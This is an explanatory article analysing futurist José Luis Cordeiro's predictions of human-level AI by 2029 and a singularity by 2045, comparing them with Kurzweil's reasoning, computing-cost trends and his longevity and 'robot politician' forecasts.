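# José Luis Cordeiro's predictions of human-level AI and the technological singularity

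## José Luis Cordeiro and the dates he has given

José Luis Cordeiro, born in Caracas in 1962, is a Venezuelan-Spanish engineer and futurist who lectures and writes about the future of technology, mostly for Spanish-speaking audiences. He has repeatedly said that he expects artificial intelligence (AI) to match human intelligence from about 2029 and the technological singularity to occur by 2045. The singularity is the point at which AI passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Both dates come from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea of the singularity.

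Cordeiro studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took a business degree at INSEAD in France and first worked as a petroleum exploration engineer. His later posts are mostly in futures studies. The Rafael del Pino Foundation's *Towards the Singularity* (2016) introduced him, for a lecture in Madrid that year, as a founding professor and energy adviser at Singularity University and as director of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened in 2009 on NASA land in Silicon Valley. It is a teaching organisation, not an accredited university. The Spanish care-sector newspaper NGD, in *El engaño de la inmortalidad* ("The immortality deception"), calls Cordeiro a promoter of pseudoscience and questions his connection with the institution.

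Cordeiro's best-known book is *The Death of Death*, written with David Wood, a British technologist who chairs the discussion group London Futurists. It came out in Spanish in 2018 and in English in June 2023. Cordeiro and Wood argue that medicine will soon be able to stop and reverse aging, and Kurzweil endorsed the book. The notes to a 2023 episode of the London Futurists podcast, *The Death of Death, with José Cordeiro*, describe Cordeiro as "a loyal follower of the ideas of Ray Kurzweil". Wood co-hosts the podcast, so there is no reason to read this as criticism.

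Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives the example of a conscious machine about as intelligent as an "average, unremarkable human being", which would be AGI but not superintelligent. IBM adds that experts have never agreed on what should qualify as AGI. Superintelligence is even more remote, and Asplanato (2026), in *La Singularidad en Inteligencia Artificial*, treats it as a matter of foresight and philosophical speculation.

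Cordeiro is openly a transhumanist, meaning he believes people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body, mind and lifespan. A conference biography, DES's *José Luis Cordeiro Mateo*, lists him as vice-chair of HumanityPlus, a transhumanist organisation. He is interested in AI largely for what it could do for human bodies and minds.

### The record since 2009

In an early statement, at the European Futurists Conference in Lucerne in 2009, Cordeiro gave no year for the singularity. He described it as a "not-too-distant moment" when AI overtakes the capabilities of the human mind and people begin to merge with machines. He said the purpose of Singularity University was to prepare humankind for this.

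In a lecture at the Universidad Continental in Huancayo, Peru, printed as *El futuro de la tecnología y la tecnología del futuro*, Cordeiro (2014) said that "we estimate" the singularity will occur between 2029 and 2045. He defined it as the moment when AI reaches human intelligence and called it the most momentous event in the present and future history of humanity. He also cited a *Time* magazine headline, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and presented immortality as just one of the singularity's consequences.

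In an interview on the same visit with Lampadia, a Peruvian opinion website, he again gave the years 2029 to 2045, this time for when AI would reach human intelligence, "according to our research". He did not use the word singularity for this. He said it would happen once computers have more transistors than people have neurons, and that machines would then think like us.

The only lecture in which Cordeiro's dates differ is the one he gave in Madrid in February 2016. The Rafael del Pino Foundation's summary defines the singularity as the moment when AI "reaches and surpasses" human intelligence and dates it to "around 2040". This is weak evidence that he changed his prediction, because the wording is the foundation's and 2040 falls inside the range he had given in Peru. He or the person taking notes may have been rounding.

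Three years later he spoke in Madrid again, and the Argentine newspaper La Nación summarized the talk in *Inteligencia artificial, robots y algo más*. The article defines the singularity as the moment when AI overtakes humans in cognitive capacity, to the point of having ideas and feelings of its own. The newspaper attributed the 2045 date to TIME and reported Cordeiro's view that the process would possibly begin as early as 2029.

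The English edition of *The Death of Death* contains the most precise version of the prediction. In a chapter on exponential change, Cordeiro and Wood report Kurzweil's prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test in 2029. A machine passes that test if judges conversing with it cannot tell it from a person. In their account, the singularity follows in 2045, and they cite Kurzweil's definition of it as the moment when AI "equals all human intelligence".

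The book closes with a chronology of life on Earth, from the Big Bang to 2099, that repeats both dates, each with Kurzweil's name in brackets. The 2045 entry has AI surpassing all human intelligence, whereas the earlier chapter had AI equalling it. Cordeiro and Wood also list AI and robot doctors working alongside human ones in the 2020s, the transfer of mental content from brain to brain in 2039, and the end of the distinction between reality and virtual reality in 2049. For 2050 they include a British Telecom forecast that humanoid robots will win the English football cup. They head these lists "Some Possibilities" and "More Possibilities", which is much milder than the tone of the lectures.

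Few of Cordeiro's statements about human-level AI date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. His recent appearances have mostly concerned longevity, with AI as a tool for speeding up biological research. The notes to his episode of the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof are undated, but they mention a $101 million XPRIZE for rejuvenation, which opened in late 2023, so the conversation is later than the book. In the episode, he predicts that AI "robot politicians" will run governments by 2035 and that AI will radically upgrade biological brains. The notes list no year for human-level AI or the singularity. Running a government would presumably require AI that is at least near human level, so the 2035 forecast fits his older range, though it doesn't restate that range.

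| Year | Occasion | Date given | What happens then | Whose date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Talk in Lucerne | "Not-too-distant" | AI overtakes the human mind | Cordeiro's |
| 2014 | Cordeiro's lecture in Huancayo | 2029 to 2045 | AI reaches human intelligence | "We", with Kurzweil's book named |
| 2014 | Interview with Lampadia | 2029 to 2045 | AI reaches human intelligence | "Our research" |
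| 2016 | Lecture at the Rafael del Pino Foundation | Around 2040 | AI reaches and surpasses human intelligence | Not stated |
| 2019 | Talk in Madrid, in La Nación | From 2029; 2045 | AI surpasses human cognition | 2029 Cordeiro's, 2045 *Time*'s |
| 2023 | Book by Cordeiro and Wood | 2029 | AI passes the Turing test | Kurzweil's |
| 2023 | The same book | 2045 | AI equals, or surpasses, all human intelligence | Kurzweil's |
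| After 2023 | Extrapolate with Rob Hof | By 2035 | AI politicians run governments | Cordeiro's |

### Whose forecast it is

How far Cordeiro presents these dates as his own varies with the audience. In Peru he spoke in the first person plural, but it is unclear whom he meant by "we" in the Huancayo lecture or by "our research" in the interview, where he was speaking as a professor at Singularity University. He described no study of his own on either occasion. In the lecture he named Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as a book about what will happen between 2029 and 2045, then said that those are the years when "we" expect the singularity. The most natural reading is that he had adopted Kurzweil's forecast and was presenting it as the shared view of a circle that includes both men.

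The Argentine summary credits the date to *Time*, but the magazine's headline about 2045 is from a 2011 cover story about Kurzweil and his ideas, so *Time* is not a second source either.

Cordeiro is more careful in the book, where he and Wood attribute both AI dates to Kurzweil and remark that the Turing test and the singularity are not their subject. Interested readers can turn to Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind*, for whose Spanish edition Cordeiro wrote the prologue. Kurzweil also gives 2029 as the date for longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of life expectancy for each year that passes. Cordeiro and Wood write that this date "seems reasonable", but they make no such judgement about the AI dates a few pages later. The evidence that Cordeiro himself predicts 2029 and 2045 therefore comes mainly from the talks and the interview, where he asserted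 both dates.

Kurzweil made his own prediction for 2029 in 1999, but accounts of what he predicted differ. He told Rose (2023), in *AI Utopia or dystopia?*, that he had predicted computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. In remarks reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, the prediction is that computers would reach "human-level intelligence" by then. Kurzweil may mean the same thing by both, since he treats the test as a good measure of human-level intelligence. The two can differ for people who don't share that view, because a machine might hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to do much of the work that people do.

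Cordeiro's agreement with Kurzweil does not give the dates more weight. When two forecasters arrive at the same year by separate routes, their agreement is some evidence that the year is about right. Cordeiro and Kurzweil did not reach their dates separately, so the dates count as one forecast, even when it is repeated in Huancayo, Madrid or elsewhere.

### What would count as the singularity

The predicted years have hardly changed since 2014, but the predicted event has. In Huancayo it was AI reaching human intelligence. In the two Madrid summaries it is AI surpassing human intelligence, and the book compares AI with the combined intelligence of all humans. These are very different achievements, and the choice between them also changes what each of the two years means.

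The 2014 definition equates the singularity with the arrival of human-level AI, which should happen between 2029 and 2045. In the 2019 version, those dates mark the beginning and culmination of a process. The book assigns them to two separate events, with a machine passing for a person in 2029 and machines matching humanity as a whole in 2045.

If AI reached the level of a capable human being in 2033 and then stopped improving, the forecast would be right by the Huancayo definition, because the singularity would have happened on time. By the 2016 definition, the condition would be only half met, because AI would have reached human intelligence without surpassing it. By the book's definition, there would have been no singularity, and the forecast would fail if nothing changed by the end of 2045. Readers could therefore call the forecast a success or a failure, depending on their sympathies,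 and quote Cordeiro accurately either way.

Cordeiro's forecast and Kurzweil's are not interchangeable, even though one derives from the other. If human-level AI came in 2027, Kurzweil's forecast that it would come *by* 2029 would be correct, but Cordeiro's forecast that it would come *between* 2029 and 2045 would strictly be wrong. It would be pedantic to hold this against Cordeiro, since he was plainly trying to persuade people that the change was close.

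None of the definitions is easy to apply. "Human intelligence" might mean an average person's or a leading expert's. "Surpassing" it needs a stated range of tasks, since, as Cordeiro and Wood point out, machines have beaten people at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016, and nobody calls that the singularity. The 2019 requirement that AI should have feelings of its own is even harder to apply, because there is no accepted test for whether a machine feels anything. The transistor count in the Lampadia interview is easy to check, but a computer could have more transistors than a brain has neurons and still not think like a person.

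"All human intelligence" is the hardest of these phrases to interpret. If it means the sum of every person's intelligence, enough copies of a human-level system would match it, and the date would depend mainly on how many computers people were willing to run. If it means the ability to solve whatever humanity's best minds could solve together, the standard is far higher, and copies of an average mind might never meet it. The book does not make clear which meaning is intended.

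Cordeiro's definitions, which compare one intelligence with another, also leave out the usual idea that nobody before the singularity can foresee what comes after it. The name comes from a comparison with physics, where a singularity is a place at which the known laws break down. The chronology at the back of *The Death of Death* continues past 2045 without a break, with entries for 2049, 2050, 2072 and 2099.

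## How he argues from exponential growth to 2029 and 2045

Cordeiro's dates depend on the idea that people expect linear change while technology changes exponentially. He explained the difference to his audience in Huancayo using the example of someone taking thirty steps. If each step is one metre, the person travels 30 metres. If the steps grow exponentially, Cordeiro said, the person goes round the Earth 26 times.

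His sum is correct. Thirty steps that start at 1 metre and double each time add up to 2³⁰ − 1 metres, about 1.07 million kilometres, or nearly 27 times the Earth's circumference. The printed lecture gives the series as 1, 4, 8, 10, 16, 32, but only doubling gives his total. The first twenty steps cover only about 1,050 kilometres, while the final step alone covers just over half the distance. This is why an exponential trend can look unimpressive for a long time and then seem to surge.

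The example leaves out how long a step takes. Thirty doublings take thirty years if each takes one year, and sixty if each takes two. It also depends on the doubling continuing.

Computer storage, which Cordeiro also mentioned in the lecture, did go through about thirty doublings between the one-kilobyte cards he remembered and a terabyte. He then made the much bigger claim that all technologies are changing in this way. In *The Death of Death*, Cordeiro and Wood support this claim partly with economic history. The United Kingdom took 58 years to double its income per head from 1780, the United States 47 years from 1839, Japan 34 years from 1885, and China less than ten years at the end of the twentieth century. This is poor evidence that progress itself is speeding up, because China could grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. The richest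 countries, which cannot grow by copying others, do not double their incomes every decade.

### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

Computing provides better evidence. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the most economical number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and Moore's law now usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Cordeiro and Wood rightly call it an empirical observation, not a law of physics. The revision reduced the projected growth over ten years from a factor of about 1,000 to a factor of 32.

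In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil claims that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Cordeiro and Wood repeat his example that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers to work out many of the details of new ones.

Kurzweil treats Moore's law as the fifth stage of a longer trend in how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. In a 2025 talk reproduced on *Ray Kurzweil*, he traced the trend from the electromechanical relays of 1939 through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and put the total improvement at 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 56 doublings, or one about every 18 months. This trend, which lasted through a world war and several complete changes of hardware, is Cordeiro's best evidence.

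Kurzweil gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that the computing speed a unit of money buys (V) is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers (W), so V = c₁W, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to speed, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises, and he calls the result double exponential growth. As evidence, he says that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by 2005.

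The argument depends most on the second assumption, that computers twice as fast produce new knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, knowledge grows more slowly. If it grew at a rate proportional to the square root of W, for example, it would increase only as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

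*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes a mathematical singularity as the point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Neither of Kurzweil's curves has one, because exponential and double exponential curves have a finite value in every year. Kurzweil shows in the appendix that some growth equations do reach infinity at a definite date, but he rejects them because matter and energy are finite. Since the shape of his curves doesn't single out 2045, he has to get the date by choosing a level and finding when the curve reaches it.

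### How Kurzweil gets the two years

Kurzweil estimated that simulating the functions of every region of the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used that as the level for one person. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much around 2023. He multiplied it by ten billion brains to get 10²⁶ calculations per second for the whole human race, which $1,000 buys around 2049.

The hardware for one brain therefore arrives about six years before 2029. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and quotes him as saying that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year. He predicted that, with both hardware and software in place, a machine would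 pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never works out from this progress in neuroscience how long the software would take to develop, so there is no way to tell whether it would be ready in time.

The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts also reconstructs. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. The hardware built each year can then perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the hardware built each year has a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil places the singularity at this later point because he considers the changes of the early 2030s not yet profound enough.

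*The Death of Death* predicts that AI will equal all human intelligence only in 2045, but by Kurzweil's arithmetic, machines reach that level more than ten years earlier. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching the whole of humanity would not be disruptive enough, or why a billion times humanity should be the right level. Kurzweil has also lowered the level without changing the year. He used to say that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 through merging with AI. In 2024, when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the singularity was still so far off, he said a millionfold, which is a thousand times less.

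Hardware has already fallen behind his forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, nearly 60 times less than Kurzweil expected for 2023. Even if every bit-operation counts as a calculation, the total is seven times less than he expected.

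The brain estimate is just as uncertain. Kurzweil notes that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times that estimate. On his accelerating curve, this would delay the hardware by only about eight years, which is one reason he could be relaxed about the uncertainty. At the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the delay would be about 17 years.

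### Transistors and neurons

In the Lampadia interview, Cordeiro uses a much simpler test, which is whether a machine has more transistors than a human brain has neurons. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons (course notes, *CS123, Intro to AI*), which Kurzweil rounds up to 100 billion.

Computers had probably passed this number before Cordeiro's 2014 interview. Ordinary computer memory uses one transistor per bit, so 16 gigabytes contain about 137 billion transistors, and laptops with that much memory were already on sale. Single processors took longer, and Cerebras passed the number in 2019 with a chip the size of a dinner plate that had 1.2 trillion transistors. Among more conventional AI chips, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 fell just short with 80 billion, and its B200 of 2024 passed it with 208 billion.

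Nobody thinks that a 2014 laptop thought like a person, so the test fails as he stated it. A transistor is a switch, while a neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 connections to others, and Kurzweil assumes in his own estimate that most of the brain's calculation happens in those connections. A better count would not fix the test, because the same computer can run a spreadsheet or a language model with the same number of transistors.

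### From one person to eight billion

In the book's version of the forecast, a machine equals one person in 2029 and all of humanity in 2045. Eight billion is about 2³³, so going from one person to everyone in those 16 years takes 33 doublings, or one about every six months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would allow 8 doublings in that time, enough to match 256 people.

This calculation assumes that there is exactly one such system in 2029, that its owners can copy it, that a million copies are worth a million people, and that each copy goes on needing the same amount of computing power. The doublings can then come from cheaper chips or from more chips, and these two trends move at very different speeds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* tracks the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and Epoch AI also estimates the total capacity available. In a November 2026 summary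 listed under *Our latest work*, it reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | 33 doublings from 2029 end in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, by Moore's law | 1.4× | 24 months | 2095 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 20 months | 2086 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months | 2054 |
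| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months | 2048 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 2044 |

Much of the growth in the lower rows, which make 2045 look realistic, comes from buyers spending more. If the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows by 49%, spending must be rising by about two-thirds a year. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to about $60 billion for the last quarter of 2025. At that rate of increase, annual spending on AI chips would equal the world's current annual output by about 2038. Spending growth will have to slow well before the 33 doublings are complete, and growth in computing power will then depend on how much each dollar buys. On Kurzweil's accelerating curve, the computing power that $1,000 buys takes 26 years to grow from the equivalent of one brain to that of ten billion.

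The assumption of a single system in 2029 errs in the other direction. A company that could run one human-level system could probably run a great many. If there were a million copies at the start, reaching eight billion by 2045 would take 13 doublings, or about one every 15 months. So whether the 16-year gap is plausible depends less on Moore's law than on how much computing power the first human-level system needs, which neither Cordeiro nor Kurzweil could have known when they gave their dates.

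Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, halving about every three months. This decline is faster than any trend in the table. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

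This figure is a poor fit for the calculation, which would end in 2038 if it were used. It measures how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, not how quickly AI acquires new ones, and the five benchmarks that Roodman (2026) used in *The plunging price of thought* cover mathematics, science and games of skill, which are a small part of what people do. The rate also varies with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. If a human-level system existed in 2029 and its running cost then fell 13-fold a year, 2045 would be a cautious date, but the benchmark trend can't be used to predict whether such a system will exist.

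### The genome forecast

Cordeiro and Wood take from Diamandis and Steven Kotler the idea that any technology will improve exponentially once it becomes digital. Their main example from medicine is sequencing the human genome, where this reasoning is easier to check than in forecasts about AI. Scientists began the first sequence in 1990 and had completed only 1% by 1997. Critics who assumed linear progress expected the rest to take centuries. But output was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%. The project finished in 2003, so exponential reasoning was plainly better than linear reasoning in this case.

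In Huancayo in 2014, Cordeiro extended the trend and said he expected that in ten years sequencing a genome would take one minute and cost $10. The 2023 book gives one hour and $100 for 2024. It moves the one-minute, $10 genome to 2029, five years later than he had expected in 2014, and does not mention the earlier date.

Cordeiro's 2014 forecast was too low by a factor of eight on cost and more than 200 on time. In 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics was advertising a genome for $80, a price that covers the materials for a machine working through large batches, and the speed record was just under four hours. The book's estimate for 2024 was closer, with the cost about right and the time too short by a factor of about four. To meet the new date, the price would have to halve about every 16 months from 2025, and the time about every six months.

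Cordeiro and Wood's figures show why the first forecast went wrong. In them, the cost of sequencing falls from $3 billion in 2003 to $10,000 in 2012, halving every six months. It then falls to $100 by 2024, halving only every 22 months. The improvement slowed down, whereas the law of accelerating returns predicts that it should speed up. Yet DNA sequencing is a favorable example for Cordeiro, because only the cost of AI has fallen faster in Roodman and Bye's comparison.

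### Whether the growth can continue

Exponential growth in the real world usually levels off because something it depends on runs out. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, argues that Kurzweil neglects physical and energy limits that could slow or stop the growth of computing. Sarosiek does not estimate when this would happen, so the objection has little bearing on 2029 and more on 2045. Kurzweil's answer on energy is that the human brain uses very little. This is a good reason to think human-level intelligence is possible on modest power, but not that engineers will achieve it by a particular year.

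His broader answer is that one kind of hardware takes over when another reaches its limits. Kurzweil has long expected computing to keep accelerating after Moore's law ends, as it did after the vacuum tube. Later evidence partly supports him. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly once they took account of new types of chip and cloud computing, but that the fall had slowed since the mid-2010s.

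Epoch AI's figures for AI chips are also mixed. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, which again means a doubling about every 20 months, whereas Kurzweil's 2005 curve implies one every 11 months by now. New hardware has kept the growth exponential, as he predicted, but the doubling time has not shortened, and he assumed it would when he set his dates.

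Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not be enough to predict ability. Kurzweil expected brain research to supply the software, but today's leading systems came mostly from training neural networks on huge quantities of text, without a detailed copy of the brain. Computing power does matter a great deal to this approach. Epoch AI reports that training with more of it has consistently produced better models, and that the amount used for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Yet its index of what the best models can do has risen in a straight line since late 2024, by 14 points a year. The index's scale is constructed, so the straight line doesn't prove that progress itself is linear. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the index how much more computing power a given model would need to equal a person, and Kurzweil's method can't produce a date without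 that number.

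## What he expects superintelligence to bring

Cordeiro expects AI to help end aging, enlarge human minds and take over much of the work of government. He has said that death will be optional by 2045, the same year he predicts for the singularity. In Reason's *How to End Human Stupidity*, an interview from a conference in Las Vegas, he said that he did not plan to die and that he would be younger in thirty years. The interview is probably from 2017, because he mentions that Elon Musk had just started Neuralink, the brain-implant company.

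### The three bridges

Cordeiro and Wood take their medical timetable from *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), by Kurzweil and his doctor, Terry Grossman. It has three "bridges", each meant to keep people alive until the next is ready. The first is a healthy life with the help of current medicine. The second is the biotechnology of the 2020s, which should let doctors change how genes work and replace old cells and tissues with younger ones. The third, mainly in the 2030s, combines AI with nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules. Robots the size of blood cells would inspect and repair the body from inside. By 2045 at the latest, people would reach biological immortality and also computational immortality, meaning that machines could read and copy minds.

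On the second bridge, AI is a research tool. Cordeiro and Wood's best example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that in 2020 predicted the shapes that proteins fold into with great accuracy. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers find molecules that act on it, which can shorten the search for a drug. On the third bridge, AI would presumably have to design the tiny robots and work out what they should repair, which may well require superintelligence. Cordeiro and Wood don't explain how it would do this.

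The book gives 2029 for longevity escape velocity, and Cordeiro gives 2030 in Extrapolate with Rob Hof. He expects human-level AI in 2029 at the earliest, which would be too late to produce that year's medical progress. The escape velocity date therefore depends on biotechnology and more limited AI, and only the 2045 date requires superintelligence.

According to Cordeiro and Wood, life expectancy in the most advanced countries rises by about three months a year, so the pace would have to quadruple by 2029. They put average life expectancy at about 50 years at the start of the twentieth century and 75 at the start of the twenty-first. That is also three months a year, so their historical figures show no acceleration.

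An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, which is a rise of about 9% a year. Life expectancy now rises by three months a year, which requires death rates at each age to fall by about 2% annually. For it to rise by a year every year, they would have to fall by about 8% annually, and a person's risk would then stay level as they aged. At a constant risk of 1% a year, typical for a 60-year-old, people would live another hundred years on average. At 5%, typical for an 80-year-old, they would live another twenty. Escape velocity therefore falls far short of immortality, although the podcast's notes also describe the 2030 forecast as "biological immortality".

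### How far AI can speed up medicine

Cordeiro and Wood quote a 2015 talk in which the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that software and data science would do more for medicine over ten years than all the biological sciences combined. Khosla was talking about digital health, where developers can release a new version every two or three years. In the same passage he said that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and that safety justifies the caution. Treatments for aging would be drugs, gene therapies or cell therapies, so they would go through the slower process. At that pace, a drug on sale in 2029 would have been in development by 2019, a year before AlphaFold's breakthrough.

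AI can shorten the search for a drug, but much of a clinical trial is spent waiting to see what happens to people. The wait is longer for aging treatments, because directly testing whether one adds ten years to the lives of healthy 50-year-olds means following them for decades. Researchers can look for earlier signs instead. In the Reason interview, Cordeiro mentions a patient whose cells were getting younger, judging by the length of their telomeres, the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes. This is only one patient, and telomere length is a poor guide by itself because, as Cordeiro points out, cancer cells also maintain their telomeres.

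The book's best counterexample is the first COVID-19 vaccines, which took months to develop instead of the usual five to ten years. Governments and companies can clearly move much faster when they want to. But the vaccine trials were quick partly because enough volunteers caught the virus within months, whereas healthy people take decades to grow old. A superintelligence might eventually simulate the body well enough to replace many trials, though it might first need data that only slow experiments can provide.

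This objection is nearly decisive against 2029 but weaker against 2045. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, the sixteen years until 2045 would leave time for one round of drug development at Khosla's pace, or about three if AI made the whole process three times faster.

Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, said in an interview with Catalán, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, that he did not believe immortality was possible. He takes the research seriously, however. He noted that scientists have already rejuvenated mice and that many accept that people could live to 150 or more, but that trials in humans have so far produced modest results. He objects to exaggerated promises, which he attributes largely to technology executives' need for funding.

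That is a good reason to discount the promises, but it doesn't make them false. Diéguez gives no biological reason why aging could never be stopped. Cordeiro and Wood quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said in 1964 that biologists had found nothing to show that death was inevitable. If Feynman was right, a cure is possible, but it could be centuries away.

Diéguez also worries that a rich elite would get the enhancements first and turn its money into a biological advantage. Cordeiro answers in the podcast that rejuvenation therapies will cost less than a cup of coffee to manufacture. But patients also have to pay for the research, and Diéguez is worried about the years before the price comes down.

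### The thousand-year mouse

The date for one of Cordeiro's medical forecasts has already passed. In the 2014 lecture in Huancayo, he said that scientists had mice that lived five years, three times their normal span, and would probably have mice that lived a thousand years within ten years.

Nobody could have confirmed this directly by 2024, when a mouse born on the day of the lecture would have been ten. At most, scientists could have projected a thousand-year lifespan from a very low death rate in mice. No result up to 2026 comes close to supporting that projection. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record, a dwarf without working growth hormone receptors, died in 2003, about a week before its fifth birthday and eleven years before Cordeiro's lecture.

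Cordeiro told Lampadia that the Methuselah Foundation, which awards prizes for long-lived mice, had helped extend their lives from a year and a half to five years. The five-year figure is the age of one exceptional mouse, not a typical lifespan. By the book's figures, laboratory mice normally live two to three years, so the record is about double the usual lifespan, not triple.

Typical gains are much smaller. The book's main example is a strain of mice from María Blasco's laboratory in Madrid, reported in 2008, that lives about 40% longer. In 2025, the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that a combination of two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, extended the lives of mice by about 30%. In a magazine extract from the book, Cordeiro and Wood also cite three studies from 2022 in which reprogramming cells reversed signs of aging in old mice. These results are promising, but a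 40% gain takes a mouse from about two and a half years to three and a half.

The 2023 book gives the goal as almost a thousand "equivalent human years". It counts the record as 180 such years, so a thousand would be about 28 ordinary years, still more than five times the record. Cordeiro may have meant equivalent years in 2014, but he compared the thousand years with mice that lived five ordinary years.

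The failed forecast is evidence that Cordeiro overestimates how fast biological research progresses, even in mice, which are easier to study because their short lives let researchers test one treatment after another. The forecast is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which he did not expect by 2024.

### Merging with machines

In Huancayo, Cordeiro compared the body to hardware and the mind to software, and said that both would become immortal within twenty or thirty years. He expected artificial brains to follow the artificial hearts and lungs that scientists had already made. Until then, he said, people would connect their brains to computers, as some games already allowed.

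Diéguez agrees that brain-computer interfaces are real and notes that they help severely paralysed patients communicate, but he regards uploading a mind to a machine as science fiction. Uploading is far beyond what interfaces do now. An interface can pick out an intended word or movement from a small part of the brain's activity, but to make someone more intelligent it would also have to send information back in a form the brain could use. Nobody knows which features of the brain make a person who they are, and engineers would need to know that to copy a mind.

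A perfect copy might not give the original person immortality either. If a machine copied a woman's mind and she went on living, the immortal copy would be somebody else, and she would still die.

### Robot politicians

Cordeiro expects AI politicians in 2035 to make more rational decisions and bring about a world without war. The closest example so far is probably Diella, an AI system that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named as minister for public procurement in September 2025. Rama remained responsible for it, so the appointment fell far short of an AI running a government.

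Better reasoning would help with some political questions, such as how much a tax will raise. But two people can agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to spend the money on pensions or schools. An AI politician would need a way to weigh people's interests against each other, and whoever chose it would hold much of the power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI.

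The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that two rational governments may go to war when neither can trust the other to keep a bargain, even if both would be better off with peace. AI might make it easier to check whether governments are keeping such bargains, which would be a better argument for Cordeiro's forecast than rationality alone.

### Whether it would be dangerous

Cordeiro's view of the dangers of AI hardly changed between 2014 and 2023. When Lampadia asked him whether thinking machines would endanger the human species, he answered "Para nada" ("not at all"). He said machines would complement people, as a mobile phone does, and make them more productive. He was slightly more cautious with Reason, conceding that there are always negative outcomes to prepare for, but said he was not worried about AI and that the real problem was human stupidity. He and Wood make the same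 remark in the 2023 book and tell readers not to see AI "as a danger".

Reason's interviewer also raised Musk's warnings about AI. Cordeiro joked that Musk might want to scare people into moving to Mars, and added that Musk couldn't be too worried if he was investing in AI himself. This doesn't follow, because people may invest in a technology they fear in order to influence it. Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for humans to keep up with AI.

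Cordeiro has adopted Kurzweil's dates but not his warning about the risks. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI potentially existential risks, though he thought technology had done more good than harm.

Cordeiro complains mainly about the regulation of medicine. He told Reason that the heavy regulation of American medicine was a tragedy, and in the podcast he blames European rules for driving longevity research to Japan and to Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone in Honduras. He seems to have made no prominent statement on the pause in AI development that many researchers called for in March 2023. Diéguez thinks strict rules have benefited aviation and asks why AI should be an exception.

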